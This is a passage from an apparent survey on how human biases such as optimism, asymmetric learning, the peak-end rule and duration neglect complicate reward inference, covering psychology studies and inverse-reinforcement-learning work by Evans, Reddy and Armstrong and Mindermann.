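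Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, replied that such cases are uncommon. In two earlier studies, participants had also guessed the average risk, and the asymmetry remained when researchers sorted good and bad news by that guess. Garrett and Sharot also dispute a simulation in which Shah's group made unbiased Bayesian agents look optimistic. The simulated agents mostly believed they were at lower risk than average, with a mean $L$ of 0.70. In data from 32 real people, the mean was 1.12, close to 1, the value at which no asymmetry arises.

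Shah's group had also found that people updated more after bad news when the events were positive, which optimism does not easily explain. Garrett and Sharot attributed this to the choice of events, most of which were rare. If the true figure is always 30% and first guesses are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, guesses that are too high are off by 35 points on average, and guesses that are too low by 15. A person who always moves halfway to the true figure will therefore shift by an average of 17.5 points downwards and 7.5 points upwards. People lower their estimates after good news about an illness but after bad news about a promotion, so the same skew looks like optimism about illnesses and pessimism about promotions. In 1,000 simulated experiments with random updating, Shah's figures produced a false asymmetry every time, compared with about 5% of the time for figures centred on the middle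 of the scale.

Garrett and Sharot then ran the task with 142 Americans and everyday events whose frequencies were centred in this way. For negative events, participants updated their estimates by 10.7 points after good news and 6.6 after bad. For positive events, they updated them by 8.7 and 7.8 points. Both differences were significant, but the difference for positive events was small.

Comparison with a Bayesian benchmark provides better evidence, because it accounts for what people know about themselves. In *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017) found that their 27 participants fell short of the Bayesian update by 3.5 points after good news and by 5.5 after bad. The participants changed their beliefs more after good news, whereas Bayesian updating would have produced a larger change after bad news. This asymmetry may be confined to beliefs about oneself. Garrett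 and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, concluded that prior beliefs could account for a similar asymmetry in estimates of risk in the population.

Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues, who included Punit Shah, a critic of the effect, published an independent replication in 2022, *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* Healthy people again revised their estimates for negative events more after good news than after bad. People with depression did not show this asymmetry, but that doesn't mean their estimates were accurate. The results for positive events were inconclusive.

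In the same year, Burton, Harris and colleagues tested events that people feel neutral about. They reported that people updated more when they learned that such an event was less likely than they had thought. If this is right, the task can produce an asymmetry even when there is nothing to be optimistic about. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, objected that the events were again mostly rare, and that the pooled results left out one of the four experiments. With all 500 participants included, three of four analyses were no longer significant, but their p-values of 0.06 or 0.07 were just above the usual limit of 0.05, and the fourth analysis still showed a clear effect.

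Garrett and Sharot also collected new data from 100 people, using events such as buying laundry detergent, and found no asymmetry in their main analysis. Of three further measures, two showed a significant bias in the opposite direction to Burton's, and Garrett and Sharot say the third agreed with Burton's. It is hard to trust any of these ways of scoring the same answers when they disagree about the direction of the bias.

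As of 2026, the evidence supports only the fairly narrow claim that people seem to respond somewhat less to bad news than to good when the news is about harm to themselves. Results for positive events conflict, and researchers have not agreed on the size of the effect. They still use the task and often take the asymmetry for granted. *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias*, a simulation from 2025, reproduces the asymmetry with agents that are optimistic by design. This shows that optimism could cause the asymmetry, but a simulation can't show that it does so in people.

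### Learning from wins and losses

Garrett and Sharot count among their supporting evidence work by Lefebvre and colleagues, published in 2017, on simple choices. In tasks of this kind a person repeatedly chooses between two symbols and has to discover from experience how often each one pays. The usual model assigns each symbol a value $V$ and, after a payment $r$, moves it by a fraction of the surprise $\delta = r - V$. Lefebvre and colleagues found that people's choices fitted better with a separate fraction, or learning rate, for each kind of surprise, and that the rate for pleasant surprises was on average the higher:

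$$V \leftarrow \begin{cases} V + \alpha^{+}\delta & \text{if } \delta > 0 \\ V + \alpha^{-}\delta & \text{if } \delta < 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose a symbol pays 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing. The value settles around the point where expected upward and downward steps cancel, so that $p\,\alpha^{+}(1-V) = (1-p)\,\alpha^{-}V$. Rearranged, this is

$$\frac{V}{1-V} = \frac{\alpha^{+}}{\alpha^{-}} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

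If the rates are 0.3 and 0.1, the person acts as if the odds of winning were three times what they are. A symbol that pays half the time seems to pay 75% of the time, and one that pays 10% of the time seems to pay 25%. More practice doesn't correct this, because each new loss still counts for too little. Such a person would turn down a guaranteed 0.6 for a symbol worth 0.5 on average. A reward-inference system that assumed the person's beliefs were accurate would infer that the person liked the symbol itself.

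The cause may be confirmation bias, the tendency to learn more readily from whatever supports a choice already made, rather than optimism in the ordinary sense. A 2022 review by Palminteri and Lebreton discusses the asymmetry together with this bias. The two explanations predict different behavior when people can also see what the rejected symbol would have paid. Someone with a confirmation bias would give less weight to its wins, while someone who simply overweights good results would not.

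Optimism can also be a starting assumption that experience corrects. *Optimism as a Prior Belief about the Probability of Future Reward* reports that people who scored as optimists on a questionnaire overestimated how often an uncertain symbol would bring a reward, and that the bias disappeared as uncertainty fell. A system inferring what a person wants could distinguish this kind of optimism from asymmetric learning by watching the person for longer. If the overestimate fades, it came from a starting assumption, and the person's later choices are better evidence of what they want.

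### What an optimistic demonstrator would do

Optimism about how long a task will take should lead people to start it late. In *The Planning Fallacy*, Brunnermeier and colleagues (2008) describe people who underestimate a task, spread their effort badly, and do most of the work at the end or miss the deadline. Suppose a report takes eight days but its writer expects it to take five. The writer starts five days before the deadline and delivers three days late. A learner that assumes the writer's beliefs were accurate infers that the writer valued the days off at the start more than punctuality. An assistant acting on that inference might fill the week before the next deadline with social engagements.

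Naive present bias would produce the same late start as optimism about the task, but the remedies differ. To tell the two apart, the learner should ask how many hours the work will take and, separately, what day it will begin, because an optimist misjudges the hours and a naive procrastinator misjudges the day.

Optimism should also lead drivers to take risky routes. Suppose the main road takes 60 minutes and a mountain road takes 40, but on one day in five a blockage on the mountain road adds two hours. The mountain road then takes 64 minutes on average. A driver who thinks blockages happen on one day in ten expects it to take 52 minutes, and so chooses the mountain road. The learner infers that the scenery or the thrill is worth at least four minutes to the driver. A navigation system built on that inference would keep choosing the mountain road for someone who only wants to get home quickly.

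The same reasoning applies to insurance. Suppose a flood would be as bad for a household as losing \$300,000, the chance of one is 1% a year, and full cover costs \$2,000 a year. The cover is worth \$3,000 a year to the household, but if its members think the chance is 0.5%, they value it at \$1,500 and decline. The learner infers that a flood would matter less to them than losing \$200,000. It might then recommend a cheaper house with a higher risk of flooding.

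These examples are deduced from what optimists believe, and the evidence about what people do is more limited. Garrett and Sharot cite research that links optimism to poor preparation for natural disasters and neglect of preventive health measures. *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change* (2025) reports that people who updated more optimistically about the consequences of climate change later did less for the environment. This correlation can't establish that the beliefs caused the behaviour, since people who don't want to change their habits have a reason to discount bad news.

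A learner shouldn't even assume that people are optimistic about rare disasters, because people tend to overestimate small risks. If the household thought the chance of a flood was 2%, it would pay \$5,000 for the cover, and the learner would conclude that a flood was worse for it than losing \$500,000. Correcting for optimism would raise that estimate further. It is safer to ask the household how likely it thinks a flood is and then check whether its other precautions fit the answer, because the students with the tutorial showed that people don't always act on their forecasts.

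## The peak-end rule and duration neglect, from 1993 to now

Someone who has been to the dentist before can remember the last visit instead of forecasting the next one, but memory has its own biases. In the early 1990s Daniel Kahneman, who co-developed prospect theory, and several colleagues found that people judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its end, which is called the peak-end rule. They also found that the length of the experience has little effect on these judgments, which psychologists call duration neglect.

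In its simplest form the rule gives the remembered intensity $M$ of an experience as

$$M = \frac{\text{peak} + \text{end}}{2}$$

Suppose a medical procedure causes pain of 8, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one minute. The peak and the end are both 8, so the patient remembers it as an 8. If another 30 seconds of pain at 6 follow, the patient remembers the whole procedure as a 7, although the total pain (intensity multiplied by minutes) has risen from 8 to 11. A patient who chooses between the two procedures from memory will therefore pick the longer one. A learner that adds up moments, as the Bellman equation does, would conclude from this choice that the extra 30 seconds were pleasant.

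### Film clips and cold water

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed 32 students short, plotless film clips, some pleasant, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and some unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each student saw half the clips in full and about the first third of the others. While watching, the students moved a slider to show how they felt, and after each clip they marked on a line how much pleasure or discomfort it had given them overall.

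The students noticed the difference in length, but it had little effect on their overall ratings. The unpleasant clips averaged 29 seconds in the short version and 84 in the long one, yet the average discomfort rating rose only from 55 to 65 out of 100. For the pleasant clips, the average rating rose from 50 to 53, a difference that chance could explain. Students rated the long film of a puppy playing with a flower slightly lower than the short one. By the end of the long film, their average slider position had dropped just below neutral.

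| Measure | Correlation with overall rating, pleasant clips | Correlation with overall rating, unpleasant clips |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| End | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Peak and end together | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Duration | 0.13 | 0.25 |

Once Fredrickson and Kahneman controlled for the peak and the end, duration was almost unrelated to the ratings. The table gives weaker evidence that endings matter. For the unpleasant clips, the worst moment alone predicted the ratings better than the worst and last moments together. Discomfort tended to grow until the clip stopped, so the worst and last moments were often nearly the same.

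An experience can separate them only if it becomes milder before it stops. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students held the other hand in the water for the same 60 seconds, then for 30 more while the experimenters warmed it to about 15 °C. The extra 30 seconds still hurt, but less for most students. The students expected a third trial and had to choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 chose the longer one, as did 24 of 37 in a repetition without moment-by-moment ratings.

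The students' choices depended on how the longer trial had ended for them. Of the 21 whose discomfort had clearly dropped, 17 chose to repeat that trial, compared with 5 of the 11 who had felt little or no relief. On average, the students also said that the longer trial had caused less discomfort overall, although it contained all the pain of the shorter trial and more. Most of them knew which trial had lasted longer but did not use that knowledge. Kahneman and colleagues attribute this to attention, arguing that a few striking moments come to mind more readily than a length of time.

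### Colonoscopies

In 1996, Redelmeier and Kahneman reported on 154 patients having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera, and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. The patients rated their pain during the procedure and judged the total pain afterwards. Their later judgements correlated with the worst pain and the pain of the last three minutes. Patients did not remember long procedures as particularly bad, even though some colonoscopies took only a few minutes and others more than an hour.

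These correlations can't establish that a gentler ending causes a better memory. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested this in a randomised trial of 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor let the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which is less painful than the rest of the examination. The patients did not know which group they were in.

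| | Usual procedure | Gentler ending |
|---|---|---|
| Peak pain | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Remembered discomfort | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Had another colonoscopy later | 48% | 53% |

The gentler ending improved the patients' memories by about a tenth. This is good evidence of cause and effect in awake patients who had a real reason to be examined, but the effect is small. The evidence is weaker for the return rate, the only result in the table that concerns what patients did. Over a median follow-up of 5.3 years, the difference of five percentage points could easily have arisen by chance. It became significant only when Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for each patient's history, the reason for the examination and what the doctor had found. Among the patients least likely to return, 43% came back after the gentler ending and 32% after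 the usual one, while the type of ending made almost no difference among the rest.

### Chocolate bars and lollipops

Researchers who build the peak-end rule into reward learners often cite a 2008 study of gifts by Do, Rupert and Wolford. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) describes the study's Halloween experiment, in which some trick-or-treaters received a full-sized chocolate bar and others received the bar followed by a piece of bubble gum. The children who received both said they were less delighted than those who received only the bar. In another experiment, undergraduates who received a great DVD and then an average one were less satisfied than those who received only the great one.

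The result has not held up well. In *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*, Mah and Bernstein (2019) calculated that the Halloween experiment was so small that it had only about a 30% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They ran three larger experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97 and found little sign of the rule. In the first, people received a Mars bar, a lollipop or both, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7. The averages were 5.72 for the Mars bar alone, 4.53 for the lollipop alone, and 5.76 for the Mars bar followed by the lollipop. If people had averaged the peak and the end, the combination would have scored about 5.1. Mah and Bernstein estimate that their data are 12 times more probable if there is no peak-end effect than if there is one.

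These people didn't add up their gifts either, since the lollipop didn't change the rating, although a scale that stops at 7 leaves limited room for an increase. They may have rated only the better gift. Nobody ate the sweets before rating them, and receiving a gift takes so little time that these studies can hardly test duration neglect. Whichever result is right, the gift studies are therefore a poor guide to how people judge an hour of pain or a week of work.

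### A plain average does about as well

The preference for the longer cold-water trial rules out the idea that people add up their pain over time, but they could be averaging it rather than relying on its peak and end. In the example of the procedure, the average pain also falls, from 8 to 7.3, when the milder 30 seconds follow the first minute. The same problem affects one of Kahneman's earlier experiments, with Varey, in which people judged a stranger's discomfort from ratings made every five minutes. They thought the series 2, 5, 8 was worse than 2, 5, 8, 4. The peak-end scores are 8 and 6, but the averages are 5 and 4.75, so someone who averaged the ratings would also have judged the shorter series worse.

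*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, a 2022 meta-analysis by Alaybek and colleagues, combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66) between the peak-end score and people's later judgements. This was stronger than the correlations for duration, the beginning of the experience, and whether it was getting better or worse, but about the same as the correlation for the plain average. Cojuharenco and Ryvkin show in *Peak-End rule versus average utility* that comparing experiences by their peaks and ends can favour the ones that are better on average, so the two rules often lead to the same choice.

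The colonoscopy trial shows how hard it is to separate the peak-end rule from a rule based on average pain. Across individual patients, remembered discomfort correlated more strongly with average pain (0.56) than with peak pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33), which favours the average. The comparison between the two groups of patients favours the peak-end rule. Patients given the gentler ending remembered 0.5 points less discomfort. Their mean of peak and final pain was about 0.45 points lower, while their average pain was only 0.2 points lower. But the uncertainty in the 0.5-point difference runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9, so the result is compatible with either rule.

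The evidence for the peak-end rule is weaker for longer experiences. In *A test of the peak-end rule with extended autobiographical events*, Kemp, Burt and Furneaux (2008) had 49 students send a daily text message about their happiness during a holiday, which lasted a week on average. The length of the holiday had no effect on how happy the students later said they had been. The peak-end rule was "not an outstandingly good predictor" of these later judgements, and several other summaries of the daily ratings also predicted them reasonably well.

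In 2016, Tully and Meyvis reproduced results that seem to show an end effect, but concluded that people don't give a moment extra weight merely because it comes last, and that other processes explain the results. One explanation may be what the ending means to the person. In a study from Fredrickson's 1990 doctoral dissertation, students talked for several hours with someone they had just met. Their opinion of the whole relationship closely matched how they had felt in the final conversation if they believed they would not meet again, but not if they expected to continue another day. A learner should therefore not give special weight to the last moment in its data, since a recording can stop at a point that the person doesn't regard as an ending.

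Back and colleagues (2025) compared people's reports of their well-being at the time with their later judgements. The effects of peaks and ends depended on whether the later question was general or specific, and on whether the researchers defined a peak as a single report, a day or a week. For example, someone whose best day fell in an otherwise miserable week would have a peak day outside their peak week.

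Duration neglect is thus better established than the particular weights in the formula. A learner that needs to model remembered evaluations could use a more flexible version,

$$M = w_p \times \text{peak} + w_e \times \text{end} + (1 - w_p - w_e) \times \text{average}$$

and estimate the weights $w_p$ and $w_e$ from data. If both are 1/2, this is the peak-end rule, and if both are 0, it is the plain average. In either case, making an experience longer at a constant intensity leaves the remembered value unchanged.

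### Acting and evaluating

The peak-end rule affects demonstrators' actions only when they choose from memory. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that the students who chose the longer trial would have kept a hand in the water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds, which is plausible, though they did not test it. A learner would infer that the last 30 seconds were unpleasant if it saw students reach for the towel, but would infer the opposite if it saw them choose which trial to repeat. No reward function that adds up moments can explain both choices. Assuming Boltzmann rationality doesn't help, because random error alone never makes people choose the worse of two options more than half the time, and more than two thirds of the students chose the longer trial.

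Suppose the graduate student has finished two 20-week projects. The first had 18 dull weeks that felt like −1, one week with an exciting result that felt like 9, and a happy final week that felt like 7. Every week of the second felt like 3. The totals are −2 and 60, but the peak-end scores are 8 and 3, so a student who follows the rule chooses another project like the first. If the learner is given the value of every week except the dull ones, it has to infer that each dull week was worth at least 2.4. An assistant that relied on this estimate might give the student more of the routine work that filled those weeks.

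People make such mistakes only when they have had similar experiences before and rely on their memory of them. A driver choosing a lane, or a patient trying a treatment for the first time, has no remembered total to consult. Even when people do have such a memory, other considerations can outweigh it. In the colonoscopy trial, 64% of the patients who ranked the procedure as the best of eight unpleasant experiences had another colonoscopy, compared with 45% of those who ranked it as the worst. But a patient's medical history and the doctor's findings also strongly predicted whether the patient returned, and experimentally changing patients' memory of the procedure had no clear overall effect on return rates.

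Chan and colleagues write a version of the rule into the Bellman equation, and so assume that people plan for peaks and endings. Some people do plan this way. When choosing between future sequences of headaches, most people in Chapman's study wanted the headaches to lessen over time. Kahneman and colleagues, however, think their own students chose the longer trial because they disliked the memory of it less, not because they were willing to suffer for a better memory.

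When people rate an experience instead of choosing one, the bias enters the data directly. For example, a passenger might rate the discomfort of two taxi rides, each a steady 1 except for a single jolt of 8. The peak-end score is 4.5 for the first ride, where the jolt comes halfway, and 8 for the second, where it comes as the taxi stops. A learner that treats these scores as totals might infer that the passenger dislikes the street where the second ride ended. The same applies to the ratings that developers use to train AI systems, when the rater watches or reads something from start to finish and then gives it one score.

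Duration neglect can depend on how an experience is presented. Liersch and McKenzie (2008), in *Duration neglect by numbers*, point out that the original demonstration did not involve memory, because people had a stranger's ratings in front of them as a list of numbers. When Liersch and McKenzie showed the ratings as graphs instead, the neglect disappeared. Telling people in advance that they will have to rank experiences may also reduce the neglect a little. In a second study by Fredrickson and Kahneman, 96 students ranked the film clips at the end of the session. For the unpleasant clips, the correlation between length and ranking was 0.24 among students who knew about the task beforehand and 0.12 among those who did not, though this difference was not quite significant.

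### Experienced, remembered and decision utility

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham used "utility" for pleasure and the absence of pain. Later economists came to use it for whatever a person's choices reveal. In 1997, Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin argued that both meanings are useful and that a third is needed to describe people's memories.

| Kind of utility | What it measures | Evidence for a learner | Better cold-water trial |
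|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | How good or bad each moment feels, added up over time | Reports during the experience | The shorter |
| Remembered | How good or bad the whole seems afterwards | Ratings after the experience | The longer |
| Decision | How much an outcome counts when the person chooses | Actions | The longer when choosing from memory, probably the shorter when offered a towel |

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from decision utility, because actions are its only data. If people chose whatever would feel best and remembered it accurately, decision, experienced and remembered utility would agree, and a learner could recover any of them from any kind of evidence. Since they don't agree, the designer has to decide which one the reward function should represent. More data can't settle this, because even exact estimates of all three wouldn't determine which one to serve.

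The argument for experienced utility is that people live through every moment, including those that count for little in their memory. Kahneman and colleagues call the preference for the longer trial a mistake. Nothing the students said suggested an advantage that would justify the extra pain, and one of them, after comparing the durations, muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." An assistant that booked the longer trial for this student would be acting on a preference he had come to doubt.

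On the other hand, an unpleasant memory is itself unpleasant and can last for years. It may also keep a patient away from an examination that would find a cancer early. If a minute of mild discomfort brings such a patient back, it is worth having even if only experienced utility matters, provided we count the whole of life and not just the procedure. Adding up moments is also open to dispute. Diener and colleagues found that people rated an imaginary life that ended on a high point as better than the same life with five more years that were pleasant but less so. Some may have overlooked the extra years, while others may care about the shape of a life as well as the amount of pleasure in it.

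Kahneman and colleagues describe a doctor who could add a period of lessening pain to a procedure solely to improve the patient's memory of it. Few patients would agree to this in advance. Yet patients who had been through both versions would generally choose to repeat the longer one, and we usually trust a choice more when it is based on personal experience. The researchers conclude that the question of which preference should count "may not have a straightforward answer".

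An assistant can at least check whether a patient's choice depends on neglecting duration. Before booking the longer procedure, it could show the patient a graph of the pain they reported during each version, with the minutes marked, and ask again which they want. A patient who switches to the shorter version had probably overlooked the extra time. If the patient still wants the gentler ending after seeing the extra minutes of pain, the assistant has good reason to treat that as a preference and book the longer version.

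## The first reward learners with explicit biases, 2015 to 2019

Psychologists and economists had already described all four biases by the time computer scientists began work on inverse reinforcement learning, around 2000. For another fifteen years, most reward learners still assumed that people plan well apart from random errors. Evans and colleagues instead wrote a program that simulates a person with false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, then used Bayes' theorem to find which versions of this simulated person best explain a record of actions.

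The simulated person chooses actions with Boltzmann probabilities, based on the expected utility

$$\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[\mathrm{EU}_{s',d+1}[a']\big]$$

where $U(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $d$ is how many steps ahead the person is looking. The second term averages over the next state $s'$ and the action $a'$ that the person expects to take there. When the person actually acts, $d$ is 0.

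Naive and sophisticated people differ only in the delay they use to predict $a'$, which is $d+1$ for a naive person and 0 for a sophisticated one.

The model represents false beliefs by having the simulated person assign a probability to each possible state of the world, such as a shop being open, and plan accordingly. The learner considers many combinations of reward function, beliefs, noise, discount strength $k$ and type of planner (naive, sophisticated or non-discounting). It gives all of them equal prior probability and calculates how well each explains the observed actions.

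### Lunch with Alice and Beth

In the main example, people walk through a small grid of streets to find lunch. The grid has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two identical donut stores, D1 and D2, with D1 slightly nearer the start. Alice sets off on the shortest route to the café but turns into D2 on the way. Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids D2. If Alice had preferred donuts, she would have gone to D1, and if she had preferred the café, she would have kept walking. So if she knows the area, no reward function makes her path optimal.

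Hyperbolic discounting can explain both paths. Evans and colleagues give each restaurant one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a meal can be tempting at first and regrettable afterwards. Suppose donuts are worth 10 on arrival and −6 a step later, the café is worth 0 and then 14, and $k$ is 1. D1 is three steps from the start, D2 is four, and the café is six by the short route or eight by the long one. From the start, D2 is worth $10/5 - 6/6 = 1$.

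| Option | Value at the start | Value one step from D2 |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | 1.3 | |
| D2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Café, short route | 1.75 | 2.8 |
| Café, long route | 1.4 | |

Alice is naive, so she heads for the café by the short route. When she is one step from D2, she prefers the donuts and goes in. Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated. She knows she would end up at D2 if she took the short route, so she compares D1 with the long route to the café and chooses the long route.

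The learner works backwards from the paths to the rewards. Suppose it knows everything in the example except the café's later reward, $V$. Alice did not go to D1, so $V/8$ must be more than 1.3. She did stop at D2, so $V/5$ must be less than 3. Together these put $V$ between 10.4 and 15. Beth's detour narrows the range to between 13 and 15, because she considered the long route worthwhile ($V/10 > 1.3$) but did not trust herself on the short one. When $k$ is also unknown, the learner can only work out which combinations of $V$ and $k$ are consistent with the paths.

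If the noodle shop is closed and Beth didn't know, she may instead have gone that way for noodles and settled for the café. A learner that assumes she was sure the shop was open should infer that she likes noodles a great deal. If it assumes she knew the shop was closed, it can't infer from her path how much she likes noodles.

With several days of data, the learner can infer that a person prefers the place they visited less often. Evans and colleagues gave it three episodes in which the same person went to a donut store twice and to the café once, by Beth's route. It inferred a 59% probability that the person prefers the café. A learner that didn't model time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the café visit only as a random error.

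### Comparing the learner with human judges

Alice and Beth are invented, so nobody can check their true preferences. Evans and colleagues instead showed the paths to people. In the first experiment, 120 subjects knew that the walker was well informed and had gone to the café twice before. They rated four explanations of each path, and gave the highest ratings to Alice yielding to temptation and Beth avoiding it.

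In the second experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations without this background. They mentioned false beliefs (for example, that the walker didn't know about the nearer donut store) and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The learner also ranked temptation below the other two, because temptation explains these paths only if the rewards fall within a narrow range, as the limits on $V$ illustrate.

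In the third experiment, 54% of the 50 people who saw the three episodes thought the walker preferred the café, close to the learner's 59%. Evans and colleagues report a 95% interval of 7 points either way, but if each person gave one answer, 7 points is about one standard error and the interval should be twice as wide. The result is then compatible with an even split. It is still evidence against people just counting visits, because if they did, nearly everyone would have chosen the donut store.

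These experiments show that the learner explains behaviour roughly as people do, but they can't establish whether the learner or people are correct. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, says that the researchers treated human judgement as a "gold standard" for simple, everyday situations. Evans and colleagues called for a better standard.

Kumar also describes a companion workshop paper from 2015, in which Evans and Goodman applied the same method to people who procrastinate, plan only a short way ahead, or judge their options from a random sample of possible futures. In the everyday situations they examined, a learner that assumed optimal planning made mistakes that could become arbitrarily large.

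### Mistaken beliefs about how the world responds

The walkers could be wrong about the state of the world, such as whether a shop was open. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, modelled people who are wrong about what their own actions will do, like a driver who expects the car to grip an icy road. They assume that such a person plans almost optimally for the world the person believes in. The equations are

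$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \tilde{T}(s'|s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

where $\tilde{T}$ is the person's belief about what each action leads to, and $V$ uses a smoothed version of the maximum. The person then chooses with Boltzmann probabilities. Ordinary Boltzmann learners use the real transition probabilities in place of $\tilde{T}$.

The learner works in two stages.

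1. It watches the person perform several tasks whose rewards it already knows, and finds the beliefs $\tilde{T}$ that make the observed actions most probable.
2. It watches the person perform a new task, keeps $\tilde{T}$ fixed and infers the reward function.

The first stage needs more than one task. If the data showed someone walking to only one destination, the learner could explain every step by assuming that the person expects any action to lead straight there. That explanation fails when the same person also has to reach other places. Reddy and colleagues' method could in principle estimate beliefs without any known rewards, but they found that this usually made the correct beliefs too hard to learn.

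They tested the method on simulated people moving around a grid of 49 squares. The controls did not do what these people expected, so pressing "left" might move them down. A learner that assumed the people understood the controls correctly failed to recover their rewards, while one that first estimated their beliefs about the controls succeeded. A third learner, which estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than the learner that estimated beliefs first.

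Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and their actions made more sense in a slower version of the game. The researchers used the slower version to work out where each player was trying to go, then chose the thruster that would take the craft there in the real game. Players landed successfully much more often with this help. They also rated whether their intended actions were carried out on a scale from 1 to 7, giving an average of 5.25 with help and 2.75 without.

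The improvement is good evidence that the assistance works, but weaker evidence about what the players believed. The assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower game would help even a player who understands gravity perfectly but reacts slowly. The study also did not test reward inference from real people, because the assistance only had to predict where the player wanted to go next.

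The illusion of control fits this form well because it is a false belief about what one's actions do. For example, a gambler might believe that throwing the dice personally gives a one in two chance of winning, when the true chance is one in three. The learner first watches the gambler bet for money. The gambler will pay up to \$12.50 for a throw that could win \$25, which reveals the false belief. If the gambler then pays at most \$10 for a throw that could win a concert ticket, the learner infers that the ticket is worth \$20 to the gambler. Using the true odds, it would have inferred \$30.

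Optimism is also an error about probabilities, but an estimate of it from one task is harder to apply to another. Reddy and colleagues assume a person has the same beliefs in every task. An optimist's beliefs depend on which outcomes the person wants, so someone who badly wants the ticket may overrate the chance of winning it by more than the chance of winning \$25. The learner would need to estimate how desire changes belief and apply that rule to each candidate reward function.

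### Why behaviour cannot separate planner from reward

Reddy and colleagues needed some known rewards, and Evans and colleagues allowed only a few kinds of planner. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of data makes such assumptions unnecessary.

The theorem assumes that the learner already knows the person's policy $\pi$ perfectly, so it can predict every action in every state. A planner $p$ takes a reward function $R$ and produces a policy $p(R)$. Together, $p$ and $R$ explain the behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$. The theorem states that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R) = \pi$.

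To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because we can define a planner the same way for their behaviour in all of them.

A machine that acts on such knowledge could do great harm. Its regret is the most reward it could have obtained minus the reward it did obtain. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

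Reversing signs shows why. Suppose the largest possible regret, $M$, occurs when a machine follows policy $b$ under a reward function $R$. If we reverse the sign of every reward, any other policy's regret is at least the amount by which it beat $b$ under $R$. Its regrets under $R$ and $-R$ therefore add up to at least $M$, so one of them is at least $M/2$. Since behaviour rules out neither $R$ nor $-R$, the machine cannot exclude the worse case.

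### Why the simplest explanation does not help

The planner in the proof looks contrived, and scientists usually reject contrived explanations by preferring the simplest theory that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. By this measure, some absurd explanations are among the simplest. Here are those explanations for the graduate student who loses sleep over a paper and still misses the deadline.

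| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the student |
|---|---|---|
| Always produces the observed behaviour | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the student does, 0 for anything else | Wants exactly what happens and never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the student does, 0 for anything else | Hates every action and always picks the worst |

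Any program that explains the behaviour can also compute it by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more lines of code turn the behaviour into any row of the table. If the shortest explanation of any kind takes 10,000 lines and the conversion takes 20, each row needs at most 10,020 lines.

The explanation we would accept is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each of the student's biases is and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that much of this information is not in the behaviour. They point out, for example, that Americans and Indians explain the same actions in systematically different ways.

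Even if the correct explanation were short, its simplicity would not distinguish it from an explanation with the opposite rewards. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the correct explanation, and the planner reverses the signs again before it plans, the behaviour is the same and the program is hardly any longer. But a machine that maximised the reversed rewards would do the worst possible thing for the student.

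Program length depends on the programming language, so the result holds only for languages that are "reasonable" in a sense Armstrong and Mindermann define. Their claim that the correct explanation is complex is a conjecture, but the sign reversal doesn't depend on it. Accounting for the program's running time doesn't remove the absurd explanations.

They conclude that the learner needs a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what people want or how rational they are that cannot be learned from observation alone. People must share such assumptions, since they often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes. In one example, Alice has a very strong poker hand, which only an unlikely hand could beat, and she calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think the odds favor her. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the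 unlikely hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but each can explain her call if paired with a different way of judging Bob's hand.

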